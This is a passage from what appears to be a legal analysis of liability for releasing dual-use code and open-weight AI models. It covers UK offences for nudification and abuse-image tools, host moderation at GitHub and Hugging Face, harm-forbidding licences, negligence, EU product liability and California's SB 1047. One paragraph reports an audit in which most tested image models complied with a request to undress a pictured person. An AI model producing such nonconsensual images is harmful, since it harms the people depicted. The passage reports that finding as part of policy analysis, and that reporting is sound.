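The takedowns probably account for part of the fall, since seized servers stop working. But Fortra did not publish the counts behind its percentage, and it had a commercial interest in reporting success. Antivirus companies had also become better at recognising Cobalt Strike, which gave criminals another reason to drop it or hide it. Some moved to rivals such as Sliver, a free open-source tool, so the number of attacks may not have fallen even if use of Cobalt Strike did. Fortra's method also depended on copyright and on criminals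 breaking its licence, so it would not work for Sliver, whose licence lets anyone copy it.

### British offences for image generators

Britain extended tool offences to AI in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026 (DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). The Act contains one offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse images and another for "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images of people. Both define a "thing" to include a program, information in electronic form or a service, so they can cover model weights and hosted models.

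| | Child abuse image generators | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
| Connection to the images | Someone made or adapted the tool for use in creating them | A reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied it for that use |
| Main defence for a supplier | Did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the tool was | Took all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent |
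| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 3 years |
| Where it applies | Whole UK | England and Wales |
| Status | Not yet in force | In force since 29 June 2026 |

Ministers described the child abuse offence as narrow. In Westminster Brief's *AI*, a record of a House of Lords debate, a minister said it was for models "optimised" to create child abuse material. The obvious target is an offender who fine-tunes an image model on abuse images and shares the result. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not require creating such material to be the tool's only or main use, so a model fine-tuned for that purpose would still be unlawful even if it could also draw landscapes.

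Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, thought this left out most of the problem. In Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a record of a debate on 2 March, she complained that the government had narrowed her original proposal to files that someone had "deliberately and exclusively" created for abuse. Lord Clement-Jones said the bill did not address general-purpose models that users could manipulate to produce the same images. Several peers cited Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which users had recently used to make sexual images of real people.

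Kidron proposed that AI providers should have to assess this risk and reduce any they found within 14 days. The government replied that her amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful online content, and that it was already extending that law to more chatbots. Kidron said officials could not assure her that the extension would cover the underlying models. The government did provide a defence for people it authorises to test models for these abilities, because the testing could itself be a crime.

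Within weeks, the government changed its account of which tools its nudification offence would cover. In January 2026, before the government had published the text, Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the offence would exclude general-purpose AI tools unless they were designed "solely or principally" to make intimate images without consent (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2026). In February, Hanson and Levitt wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that it would cover every generator of intimate images, including those used with consent. In March, Baroness Levitt told peers that it applied "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

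The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is closer to the later statements. It contains no primary-purpose test, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant intended to supply a nudification tool, only that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant intended to. This is in tension with Levitt's assurance in the same debate that criminal law very rarely punishes accidents. Kidron replied that someone who accidentally poisons children's food does not get "a free pass".

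Most general-purpose image models should still fall outside the offence. A reasonable person would not think a company supplies a tool for illustrators "for use as" a nudification tool merely because the tool can make nudified images. That could change if the company advertised a mode for undressing people, or kept supplying an unchanged model after it became notorious for that use.

SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, notes that a parliamentary committee found "no legitimate reason whatsoever" for nudification apps in 2025. A ban on these apps is easier to justify than a ban on exploit frameworks, because few lawful users would lose anything. Enforcing the ban is harder, because many of these services operate from outside the UK. The offence covers British people and companies abroad, but Levitt accepted that prosecutors generally need a connection to the UK. American officials have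 used other laws against such services. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's unfair competition law.

### What tool offences would mean for a releaser

Someone who releases a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be liable under Article 6 or section 202c, even if the model writes excellent exploits, because it was not designed primarily for crime. The export control on intrusion software is also unlikely to apply, since it exempts published software and covers programs specially designed for intrusion. A company that sold private copies of a model fine-tuned to write exploits might need a licence. Section 3A poses a greater risk. Weights are electronic data, the releaser posts them openly, and a careful laboratory tests a model's hacking ability before release. If the tests show that the model is good at hacking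 and the laboratory publishes it anyway, the test report could help prove that the laboratory believed criminal use was likely. A laboratory that ran no tests would leave less evidence, so section 3A creates a bad incentive to skip them.

The nudification offence could affect releasers of image models more directly, because a defendant has to prove that it took all reasonable steps. A releaser, unlike a host, has to take those steps before publication, for instance by removing sexual images from the training data. Fine-tuning can undo much of that work. No court has decided whether such precautions are enough, or whether "all reasonable steps" could require keeping the weights private. Someone who publishes a fine-tuning file for undressing people has a much weaker defence. A site that unknowingly hosts such a file commits no offence if it removes the file promptly after learning what it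 is. Under the Act, an informal group of maintainers can also commit the offence as a body, and anyone who helps manage the group and consents to the offence is personally liable too.

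## Hosting platforms and licences as private regulators

Britain's nudification offence does not apply to hosts that act promptly, so a host that is unsure about a file has good reason to delete it. GitHub and Hugging Face, the main sites for sharing code and AI models, constantly decide whether to remove files, usually under their own rules and without a court order. Some people who release code or models also try to control users directly, with licences that forbid harmful uses.

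### Why complaints go to the host

A program's author may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money, but a host has a known address and can take a project off its site within minutes. Record labels took their complaint about youtube-dl to GitHub, and did not sue the maintainers even after GitHub reinstated the project.

A host also has to consider its own liability. Under section 512 of the DMCA, an American host does not have to pay damages for its users' copyright infringement if it follows a notice-and-takedown procedure. GitHub processes hundreds of these takedowns a month and receives thousands of other notices that are automated, incomplete or inaccurate. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act blocks most other civil claims over what users post, but not federal prosecutions. In the European Union, a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content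 and does not act quickly.

*Cox* reduced hosts' copyright risk. GitHub and several other companies had asked the Supreme Court to require "conscious, culpable conduct" that substantially assists infringement, and the majority adopted an even narrower rule. But the ruling covers only contributory infringement, so hosts still have a reason to stay within the safe harbour.

A payment company can pressure a host without any legal claim by threatening to stop processing its customers' cards, and a politician can do so by demanding explanations in public. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars officials from coercing private companies into punishing someone else's speech. A publisher who lost a host through official pressure would have to prove both that officials coerced the host and that the code or weights were speech.

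### The Exchange exploit

In early March 2021 Microsoft fixed several flaws in Exchange Server, its email software, that Chinese state-linked hackers were already exploiting. About a week later the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept, code that demonstrates an attack, on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Jang had deliberately left errors in the code, but Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) explains that it needed only slight changes to work.

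GitHub removed a researcher's Exchange Server exploit because it targeted a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were using. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* describes the dispute that followed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, argued that a public exploit can push organisations to install a fix. Other analysts replied that some small organisations cannot install fixes quickly. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary urged researchers to keep their exploits private and publish defensive advice based on them.

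Some critics suspected GitHub of protecting its parent company. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, answered that GitHub had also removed malicious code aimed at other companies' products. A better objection was that GitHub's reason would also justify removing many of the exploits that defenders most need to study, including many in Metasploit, because they target flaws that criminals are using.

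That April, GitHub proposed new rules that separated "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code" published for research. SecurityWeek reported that many researchers disliked the draft. After a month of public comments, GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced a revision that expressly allowed dual-use security projects and promised to assume that their authors meant well. The revision also gave authors a right to appeal to GitHub.

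GitHub's current policy forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for instance by delivering malware or controlling infected computers. If attackers abuse a dual-use project very widely, GitHub may restrict access to it to disrupt an attack that uses the site to distribute the code. It usually requires visitors to log in. It removes the project only as a last resort and tries to keep restrictions temporary.

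GitHub's 2021 reason for removing Jang's code would probably not justify removal under this policy. Attackers were exploiting the Exchange flaws, but GitHub did not accuse them of getting the code from Jang's page. The allowance for research is also limited for maintainers who publish on npm, GitHub's registry of ready-to-install JavaScript packages, because GitHub regards npm as a place for running code rather than studying it.

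A harder case came in May 2026, when GitHub banned a researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse, who had published six Windows exploits in a dispute with Microsoft. Jang had published after Microsoft released a fix, but this researcher had released at least some exploits without warning and had also threatened the company. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* reports that GitHub gave no reason for the ban, and argues that the ban would achieve nothing because the code was already circulating. Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026) reports that the researcher moved to GitLab, a competing host, which suspended the new account within days. Microsoft owns GitHub but not GitLab, so its ownership cannot explain both decisions. But without a stated reason, other researchers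 cannot tell which part of the conduct broke the rules.

### Six weeks without Tornado Cash

GitHub suspended Tornado Cash's repositories and its contributors' accounts in August 2022, after the Treasury sanctioned the mixer. A company can owe a civil fine for serving a sanctioned party even if it did not know it was breaking the rules, so GitHub had little reason to wait for clarification.

The sanctions notice did not make clear whether it covered the source code. The Open Source Initiative pointed out in *Did the US Treasury censor code or illegal actions?* that "Tornado Cash" was the name of both the published software and a particular service that used it. It asked the Treasury in mid-August which one the sanctions covered. Matthew Green, the researcher who had challenged section 1201, reposted the code on GitHub with EFF's support, and GitHub left his copy up. GitHub seems to have worried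 more about serving a sanctioned organisation than about the code itself.

On 13 September the Treasury said that Americans could copy the code and put it online for others to view. GitHub restored the repositories the following week, but in "read-only" mode, according to The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode*. People could study and copy the code but not update it there. Open Source For You's *Tornado Cash Codebase Is Partially Restored On GitHub* (2022) reports that Preston Van Loon, an engineer who had just sued the Treasury over the sanctions, called this progress and asked GitHub to restore the repositories fully.

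### Rules for AI tools

GitHub later adapted its exploit policy for AI. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) introduced a ban on projects for making disinformation or nonconsensual intimate images. In the public discussion, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, GitHub staff said that the ban would not affect general-purpose image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and that uncensored models would generally be acceptable unless a project was specifically for a forbidden use. One commenter objected that the ban would then achieve little, because people commonly make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion.

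GitHub soon applied the policy to DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, telling its developer to remove links to a site known for fake pornography of real people. He replied that the links led only to the site's forum, and said he would offer his next improvement only to selected customers. GitHub wanted to keep the research public, but enforcing its rule may have led him to restrict access to some of it.

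GitHub's current rule also bans AI projects meant for making child sexual abuse material or violent extremist propaganda. To decide what a project is for, GitHub looks at the project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links, and at the help its maintainers give users. A court looking for inducement would want much of the same evidence, but GitHub can act on it without showing that anyone has misused the project.

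Hugging Face hosts over 3 million models and 2 million "Spaces", apps that let visitors use a model without downloading it, according to its *Hub documentation*. Its policy forbids sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, and private information published without permission, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Anyone uploading a model that could generate child abuse or pro-terrorist material must first take steps to reduce that risk.

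If users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face can respond in stages, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. It can make the model less prominent, ask the owner to "gate" it or make it private, or disable access. A gated model is available only to people who log in, share their contact details and accept the owner's conditions. Owners can also approve each request themselves. Gating creates a record of who downloaded the model, but it doesn't stop an approved user from passing on a copy.

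Enforcement has fallen well short of these rules. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that Hugging Face held dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces by giving each an AI-generated picture of a person and a six-word request to make the person topless, and seven complied. The Next Web reported that only 3% of the tools in the audit had any moderation.

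The test used one picture and one prompt, so it shows how easy misuse was but not how common. That ease undercuts the excuse that only skilled users can get such images. Hugging Face can also switch a Space off for everyone. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically searched for Spaces capable of producing these images, which suggests that a host could do the same.

In a letter published on 30 July by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), a senator asked Hugging Face how it reviewed such tools before they became public. The letter put the company's moderation under political scrutiny but did not order any changes.

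### Copies after removal

Civitai, a site popular for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025. It cited new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The ban covered models made for political satire as well as those made for pornography. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another site, Tensor.Art, soon restricted celebrity and pornographic models under similar pressure. Payment companies can cause such restrictions without finding that any particular model is unlawful.

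Civitai's users began organising an archive before the ban took effect. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Removal from Civitai still made the models harder for casual users to find.

These models were easy to move because most files of this kind are small adapters that modify a larger image model. If each is 200 megabytes, 5,000 fit on a one-terabyte drive. Source code is usually smaller still, so a maintainer who loses a GitHub account can put the project on another site in minutes. The maintainer mainly loses the project's audience, bug reports and discussions.

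A very large model can take up a terabyte, so 10,000 downloads would mean sending out 10 million gigabytes. At an assumed price of five cents a gigabyte, that costs the host $500,000, though large buyers can pay much less. GitHub's acceptable-use policy lets it throttle or suspend accounts that use too much bandwidth, so a free account there can't replace a model host.

A host therefore has more power over a very large model than over a code library, especially if the model comes from a university group without money for servers. A well-funded company can pay for its own downloads or use another host, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China. BitTorrent, which Mistral used for Mixtral, spreads the cost among the people sharing the file. Hosts have the least power over small adapters, which include many of the models built for abuse.

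### Licences that forbid harm

Douglas Crockford, an American programmer, published software under a licence that required people to use it "for Good, not Evil". By his account, IBM asked for an exception and he gave the company permission to use the software for evil. The condition was a joke, but it broke the Open Source Definition's rule against restricting what software can be used for, and some software distributors refused to include his code.

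Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, forbid a longer list of uses. BigScience, an international research project, released its BLOOM language model under one in July 2022, and the makers of Stable Diffusion used a similar licence the next month. BLOOM's licence lets people use, change and share the model but forbids uses such as giving medical advice or predicting whether someone will commit a crime. As with copyleft, anyone who shares the model or a modified version must pass on the same restrictions. The licence is not open source, however.

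Other releasers attach a separate policy. Meta's policy for Llama has prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but there was no public sign it sued anyone. Some Chinese developers have dropped such restrictions. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lists no forbidden uses.

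### Who can enforce the restrictions?

Normally only the party that granted the licence can enforce it. In the United States, its strongest claim would be for copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that a person who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. But in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit required a connection between the breach and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Sharing weights without the required restrictions would probably meet this requirement. It would be harder to show that someone infringed copyright by using a lawfully downloaded model to write a threatening letter.

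Copyright may not protect model weights, because American law requires a human author and a training process sets the weights. Without copyright, whoever released the model would have to enforce the licence as a contract and show that the user had agreed to its terms. That would be difficult if the user got the file from someone else. A victim of fraud committed with the model is not a party to the licence and would have to persuade a court that it gave her a right to sue.

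No court appears to have enforced an open-weight licence's ban on harmful use against someone who misused the model. The releaser rarely learns about the misuse, and someone willing to commit fraud is unlikely to obey a licence. The ban has more effect on a company whose lawyers read the terms before its staff use a model.

Hosts can enforce these terms more easily by removing a file, and the copyright owner need not be involved. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model partly because the terms of the software behind it forbade political uses. The site still carried models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice, so a host's enforcement can be selective.

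### Does forbidding misuse disprove intent?

A licence's ban on misuse is some evidence that the releaser did not want it, especially if the releaser's other conduct is consistent with the ban. Cox's warnings to its subscribers helped its case. Taylor Huddleston had also warned NanoCore's buyers, but he admitted that he meant to help some of them break the law. A court would give little weight to a licence that forbids fraud if the releaser's launch post teaches people to write fake bank messages.

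A licence's ban on misuse helps the releaser less where the law does not require a purpose to cause harm. Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, a detailed ban on hacking could suggest that the releaser thought hacking was likely. For the nudification offence, a prosecutor could argue that a licence nobody enforces falls far short of "all reasonable steps". Neither a ban on misuse nor an "as is" clause, which disclaims responsibility for defects, binds the victim.

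### What a host can do to a releaser

GitHub and Hugging Face would probably accept a general-purpose model that can write exploits, provided its publisher did not promote it for attacks. A host may judge the project by its examples, links and documentation, so the publisher would need to choose them carefully. Both hosts let users contest a removal, but the host decides the outcome. Suing a host would be difficult, because hosts' terms usually give them wide discretion.

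When a host acts matters more than the formal penalty. A small research group may be unable to distribute a model widely if the host refuses it before anyone downloads it. If the host instead removes a popular model a week after release, the group loses its page and perhaps its account, but copies are already in circulation.

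## Negligence and product liability for free software and free models

A stranger injured through the misuse of a program is not a party to its licence, so they have to rely on tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from those responsible. Negligence is the most general tort claim, and it applies to AI developers without any new statute. Product liability may also apply, and the European Union is about to extend its product liability rules to software.

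### The four parts of a negligence claim

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model's weights without testing how well the model can hack. An extortionist uses the model to write software that locks a hospital's computers. Surgeons have to postpone an operation, and the patient loses the use of a hand. To win damages from the laboratory, the patient must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the law required the laboratory to take reasonable care to avoid harming people like him. American courts normally presume this duty when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical injury, though judges make exceptions on policy grounds. Breach means that the laboratory failed to take that care, for instance by skipping the tests a reasonable developer would have run. Damage means a loss that the law compensates, such as a crippled hand.

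Causation is harder to prove. The patient must show that the laboratory's carelessness made a difference, not just that the extortionist used the model. He needs evidence that testing would have led the laboratory to fix or withhold the model, and that the extortionist could not have used another one. He must also show that his injury was closely enough connected to the carelessness, a requirement American lawyers call proximate cause.

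### Why software authors have usually won

Most disputes over faulty software have involved its users. According to *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), American courts have mostly enforced "as is" clauses against these users since the mid-1990s. Such a clause defeats a claim by a company whose records a free program has corrupted, but not a claim by the patient, who is not a user of the software.

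The economic loss rule stops most negligence claims for purely financial harm. It would not stop the patient's claim, but it could stop a claim by someone who sent her savings to a fraudster after reading an email the model wrote. The rule has exceptions. Choi cites research showing that courts have allowed some claims over data breaches, and Nobel and colleagues cite an argument that destroyed data counts as damaged property.

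The main obstacle to liability in misuse cases is the criminal's intervening act. Courts traditionally tended to blame the criminal alone. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, reports that most American courts now hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else to cause harm if this was reasonably foreseeable, according to key findings reproduced in the blog post *AI Liability* (2024). Some courts require the misuse to have been especially foreseeable, and others may refuse liability even then. Public debate about AI misuse would help a victim prove foreseeability, as would the precautions that leading laboratories take. A developer could reply that many of these dangers are new and have never materialised.

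The duty to prevent misuse by others varies widely. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory storing anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill, but car dealers have no duty to check that their customers hold valid driving licences. Ramakrishnan (2026) discusses both examples in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* and imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to rob cryptocurrency wallets. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely because the model taught well. But he rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. A model that teaches programming seems closer to the car example, while one that can design a new pathogen seems closer to the anthrax.

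### Putting numbers on a safety test

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness. If a precaution costs *B*, and skipping it creates a probability *P* of a loss *L*, skipping it is careless when *B* < *P* × *L*. Juries rarely do this calculation, since judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, but the test shows which facts matter.

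Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing the laboratory's model for hacking ability would cost $2 million, including the delay, and that an attack on hospitals would cause $500 million of harm. Assume for now that the tests would reveal any danger and that the laboratory could remove it. Skipping the tests is then careless if the release adds more than a 0.4% chance of an attack, because 0.4% of $500 million is $2 million.

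| Invented situation | Chance of attack without the release | Chance with it | Added chance, *P* | *P* × *L* | Careless to skip the $2 million test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable is available | 1% | 3% | 2 percentage points | $10 million | Yes |
| Anyone can already download a similar model | 2.9% | 3% | 0.1 percentage points | $0.5 million | No |

Testing this model can prevent only the harm that its release adds, which is its marginal risk. A lawyer who instead multiplied the total chance of an attack after the release, which is 3% in both rows, by $500 million would get $15 million and call the laboratory careless in either case. To establish the marginal risk, each side would hire experts to argue about what the extortionist could have done without the model. A similar hosted model would be only a partial substitute, because its host might notice the attack and close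 the account.

The tests' value also depends on the assumption about fixing the model. If the tests catch only half the dangers, they are worth $5 million in the first row, which still justifies their cost. But if users can cheaply undo the fix, the tests are worth very little unless the laboratory is willing to keep the weights private. NTIA's *Public Safety* suggests that weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release may work, though researchers know little about how well.

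If no fix would last, the real precaution is not to publish. *B* then includes what hospitals, researchers and small companies would lose without the model, which could be far more than $2 million. A jury in a negligence case can weigh those benefits. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence largely for this reason, since strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm however useful the model was to everyone else.

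If ten laboratories published similar models in the same month, each could argue that its own release added no harm because the other nine models were available anyway. A court would probably resist letting all ten escape liability on that ground, but it would have to decide how to divide the blame.

### Is an irreversible release legally safer?

Nobel and colleagues argue that current law rewards the wrong kind of openness, because the most irreversible kind of release may carry the least legal risk. A developer that publishes dangerous weights gives up control of them and can argue that any misuse is too remote from its own conduct. It can also argue that it was not careless to omit safeguards that users cannot remove, because nobody could have built them. As modified copies spread, victims may be unable to trace the harm to any one developer.

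Openness about safety may increase a developer's legal risk. Published test results and operating logs create what Nobel and colleagues call a "paper trail" that a plaintiff can use to prove carelessness. A developer that publishes its weights but not its safety records could be in a better legal position than one that keeps its weights private and explains their dangers.

The argument about impossible safeguards takes the release for granted, which weakens it. RAND's primer advises developers to install robust safeguards and to release models in ways that make it harder for others to remove them. If a safeguard will not survive publication, that is a reason to offer the model through a hosted service or to give it only to vetted users. A developer who publishes a dangerous model anyway may be careless in doing so, even if no safeguard could have survived.

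Proof is a more serious problem. Ramakrishnan points out that a host's logs can show that a criminal used its model, while victims of a downloaded model may never find out which model it was. He expects negligence law to partly correct this, because a jury can treat choosing a riskier form of release as careless in itself. Courts also sometimes relax the rules of proof when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. An appeals court made the shipowner pay full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved him. This would not help a hospital that cannot identify the model, because, unlike the sailor's family, it would not know whom to sue.

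A developer's safety records can hurt it in a lawsuit, but good records are also its best proof that it took care. RAND's primer says courts give great weight to industry practice, so a laboratory that skips tests its competitors run gives a plaintiff strong evidence. Ramakrishnan still worries that the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them, and he wants regulators or independent experts to check their work before anyone is hurt.

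### Unpaid maintainers

Wider liability could ruin small projects. Choi cites an estimate that about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have a single maintainer. Nobel and colleagues warn that individuals and small teams cannot afford litigation, so broad liability could drive them out and leave the field to large companies.

Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, nevertheless thinks open-source authors should be liable for some careless mistakes. People who donate contaminated food or blood can be liable for the harm, even if they meant well and charged nothing. Legislatures have protected many of these donors, but usually not against claims of gross negligence (extreme carelessness). Choi would hold people who donate code to professional standards or make them liable only for gross negligence. He would also give hosts such as GitHub their own duties and exempt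 purely academic publication. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi 2026) applies the same reasoning to models and traces the idea of an open-source exemption to a discredited theory that charities should be immune from lawsuits.

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 shows how the choice between ordinary and gross negligence could matter. Lasse Collin was the only maintainer of XZ Utils, an unpaid hobby project that almost every Linux system includes. Several unknown people pressed him to share control, and in January 2023 he let a contributor known as Jia Tan change the code directly. A year later Jia Tan added a backdoor into users' computers, which a volunteer named Andres Freund discovered before it spread widely. If it had spread, a jury applying ordinary negligence might have blamed Collin for trusting someone he had never met. He would probably have won under a gross negligence standard,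 but he would still have needed a lawyer.

The objection about small projects is therefore a good reason to limit claims against volunteers, but a much weaker reason to limit claims against a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and can afford to test it.

### Free models under American product liability

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia*, the Florida case over a teenager's death, the trial judge let a product liability claim over Character.AI's chatbot proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) favours product liability because it focuses on defects in the product rather than the developer's practices, which outsiders often cannot see.

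Ramakrishnan is more doubtful. Training produces a model's weights by trial and error, so a developer's mistake may lie in its testing or its decision to release, and asking a jury whether the model could have had a better "design" can be confusing. This is especially true in cases of misuse, because a model that writes malicious code for an extortionist has done what its user asked and may have no defect in the ordinary sense.

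Product liability also covers only commercial sales and distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks a release without any commercial motive almost certainly falls outside it. Product liability may still apply to a company that gives away weights to increase demand for something else it sells, much as a manufacturer can be liable for a free sample. Ordinary negligence could apply to either kind of release.

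### Europe's Product Liability Directive

European Union Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules, so those rules would govern a claim over the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights that Moonshot published in early November.

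An injured person sues under national law, and countries have little freedom to make that law stricter or more lenient than the directive. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill that would replace the country's 1989 product liability act. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They must use the existing national law, which judges have to interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

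The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Choi quotes its explanation that such products are "by definition not placed on the market". The directive does not let a manufacturer contract out of its liability to an injured person, so an "as is" clause does not remove that liability.

A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services can rely on the exclusion only if the software is free and open-source, which the directive's preamble describes as software that anyone may run, study, change and share. Meta's restrictive Llama licence probably does not meet this definition. DeepSeek's MIT licence gives users the necessary freedoms, though a court might ask whether weights without the training code and data are really open-source.

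To qualify for the exclusion, the software must also be supplied non-commercially. The directive's definition of commercial supply expressly includes supply free of charge. According to the preamble, software is commercial if it is supplied in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security and compatibility, so a company that asks for neither could argue that it is outside the directive. Under the preamble to a related law, the Cyber Resilience Act, software is also commercial if the manufacturer uses it as a platform to earn money from other services. The exclusion therefore probably does not cover a company such as Moonshot, which also sells hosted access to Kimi, but probably does cover a university group that publishes a model for other researchers. No court has yet ruled on either case.

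A company that loses the exclusion is not automatically liable. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so it would not help someone who lost only money to a fraudster. The victim must also show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts consider foreseeable use and some foreseeable misuse, but the preamble's examples of misuse involve inattentive workers and children, not criminals such as extortionists. If a defect contributed to the harm, the company cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party also contributed.

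A company that builds a free model into a commercial product can be liable for the model's defects even if the original developer is exempt. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer, which could include a company that sells a fine-tuned model.

### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation from 2024, requires manufacturers to build secure products and fix their flaws. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

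The act has a separate category for "stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturers. A typical example is a foundation that looks after a widely used code library. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some serious problems, but they cannot be fined under the act. Volunteers who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under it.

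A non-profit that supports an open model might qualify as a steward, while a company that earns money from its own model would more likely be a manufacturer. Either way, the act concerns security flaws in the software itself, so it mostly doesn't cover a model without such flaws that helps a criminal attack someone else's computer. The act also gives victims no compensation, though a court deciding a product liability claim can treat a breach of mandatory security rules as evidence of a defect.

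### What a releaser should expect

Nobody appears to have sued the releaser of an open-weight model in 2025 or 2026 over a stranger's misuse of it. The early lawsuits Ramakrishnan lists, against Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI, concern hosted chatbots. The closest to such a suit is *St. Clair v. X.AI*, filed in January 2026 over sexual images of the plaintiff that users had made with Grok. xAI ran that service and could have blocked the requests, so the case will not settle what duty someone owes after publishing weights.

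The first such case will probably involve physical injury, a company with money and a model that investigators can identify. A large attack could lead to lawsuits in many American states, each with its own rules, and RAND's primer warns that the damages could bankrupt a developer. State courts may eventually get some common guidance from a project of the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Ramakrishnan as one of the project's reporters.

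Until then, a releaser's most useful evidence may be a dated comparison, made before publication, of its model with those anyone could already download. If the comparison shows that the new model adds little danger, it supports a low *P*. If it shows a large jump in ability, the releaser has to decide whether to publish, knowing that a jury may later see the result.

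## Laws and bills that address open-weight releases

In a negligence case, a jury decides only after somebody gets hurt what the releaser should have done. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, the European Union and Washington have tried to set the rules in advance. Each time, they have had to decide whether the releaser is responsible for versions that other people modify.

### California's SB 1047

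State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

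The duty extended to "derivatives", which included copies that other people had fine-tuned. Responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only if they used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million. Removing a model's safeguards cost far less than that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for almost every dangerous version.

Opponents of the bill often failed to mention its limits. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, which was a rough test of marginal risk. Its shutdown requirement covered only the copies that the developer controlled. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the safety duties, so victims could not sue under the bill.

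Meta, many start-ups and some academics opposed the bill. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate the finished product. Supporters answered that a company able to spend $100 million on training could afford to test for catastrophic abilities. Ng's comparison works well for everyday misuse, but less well when a developer's own tests have shown that its model can help someone make a bomb.

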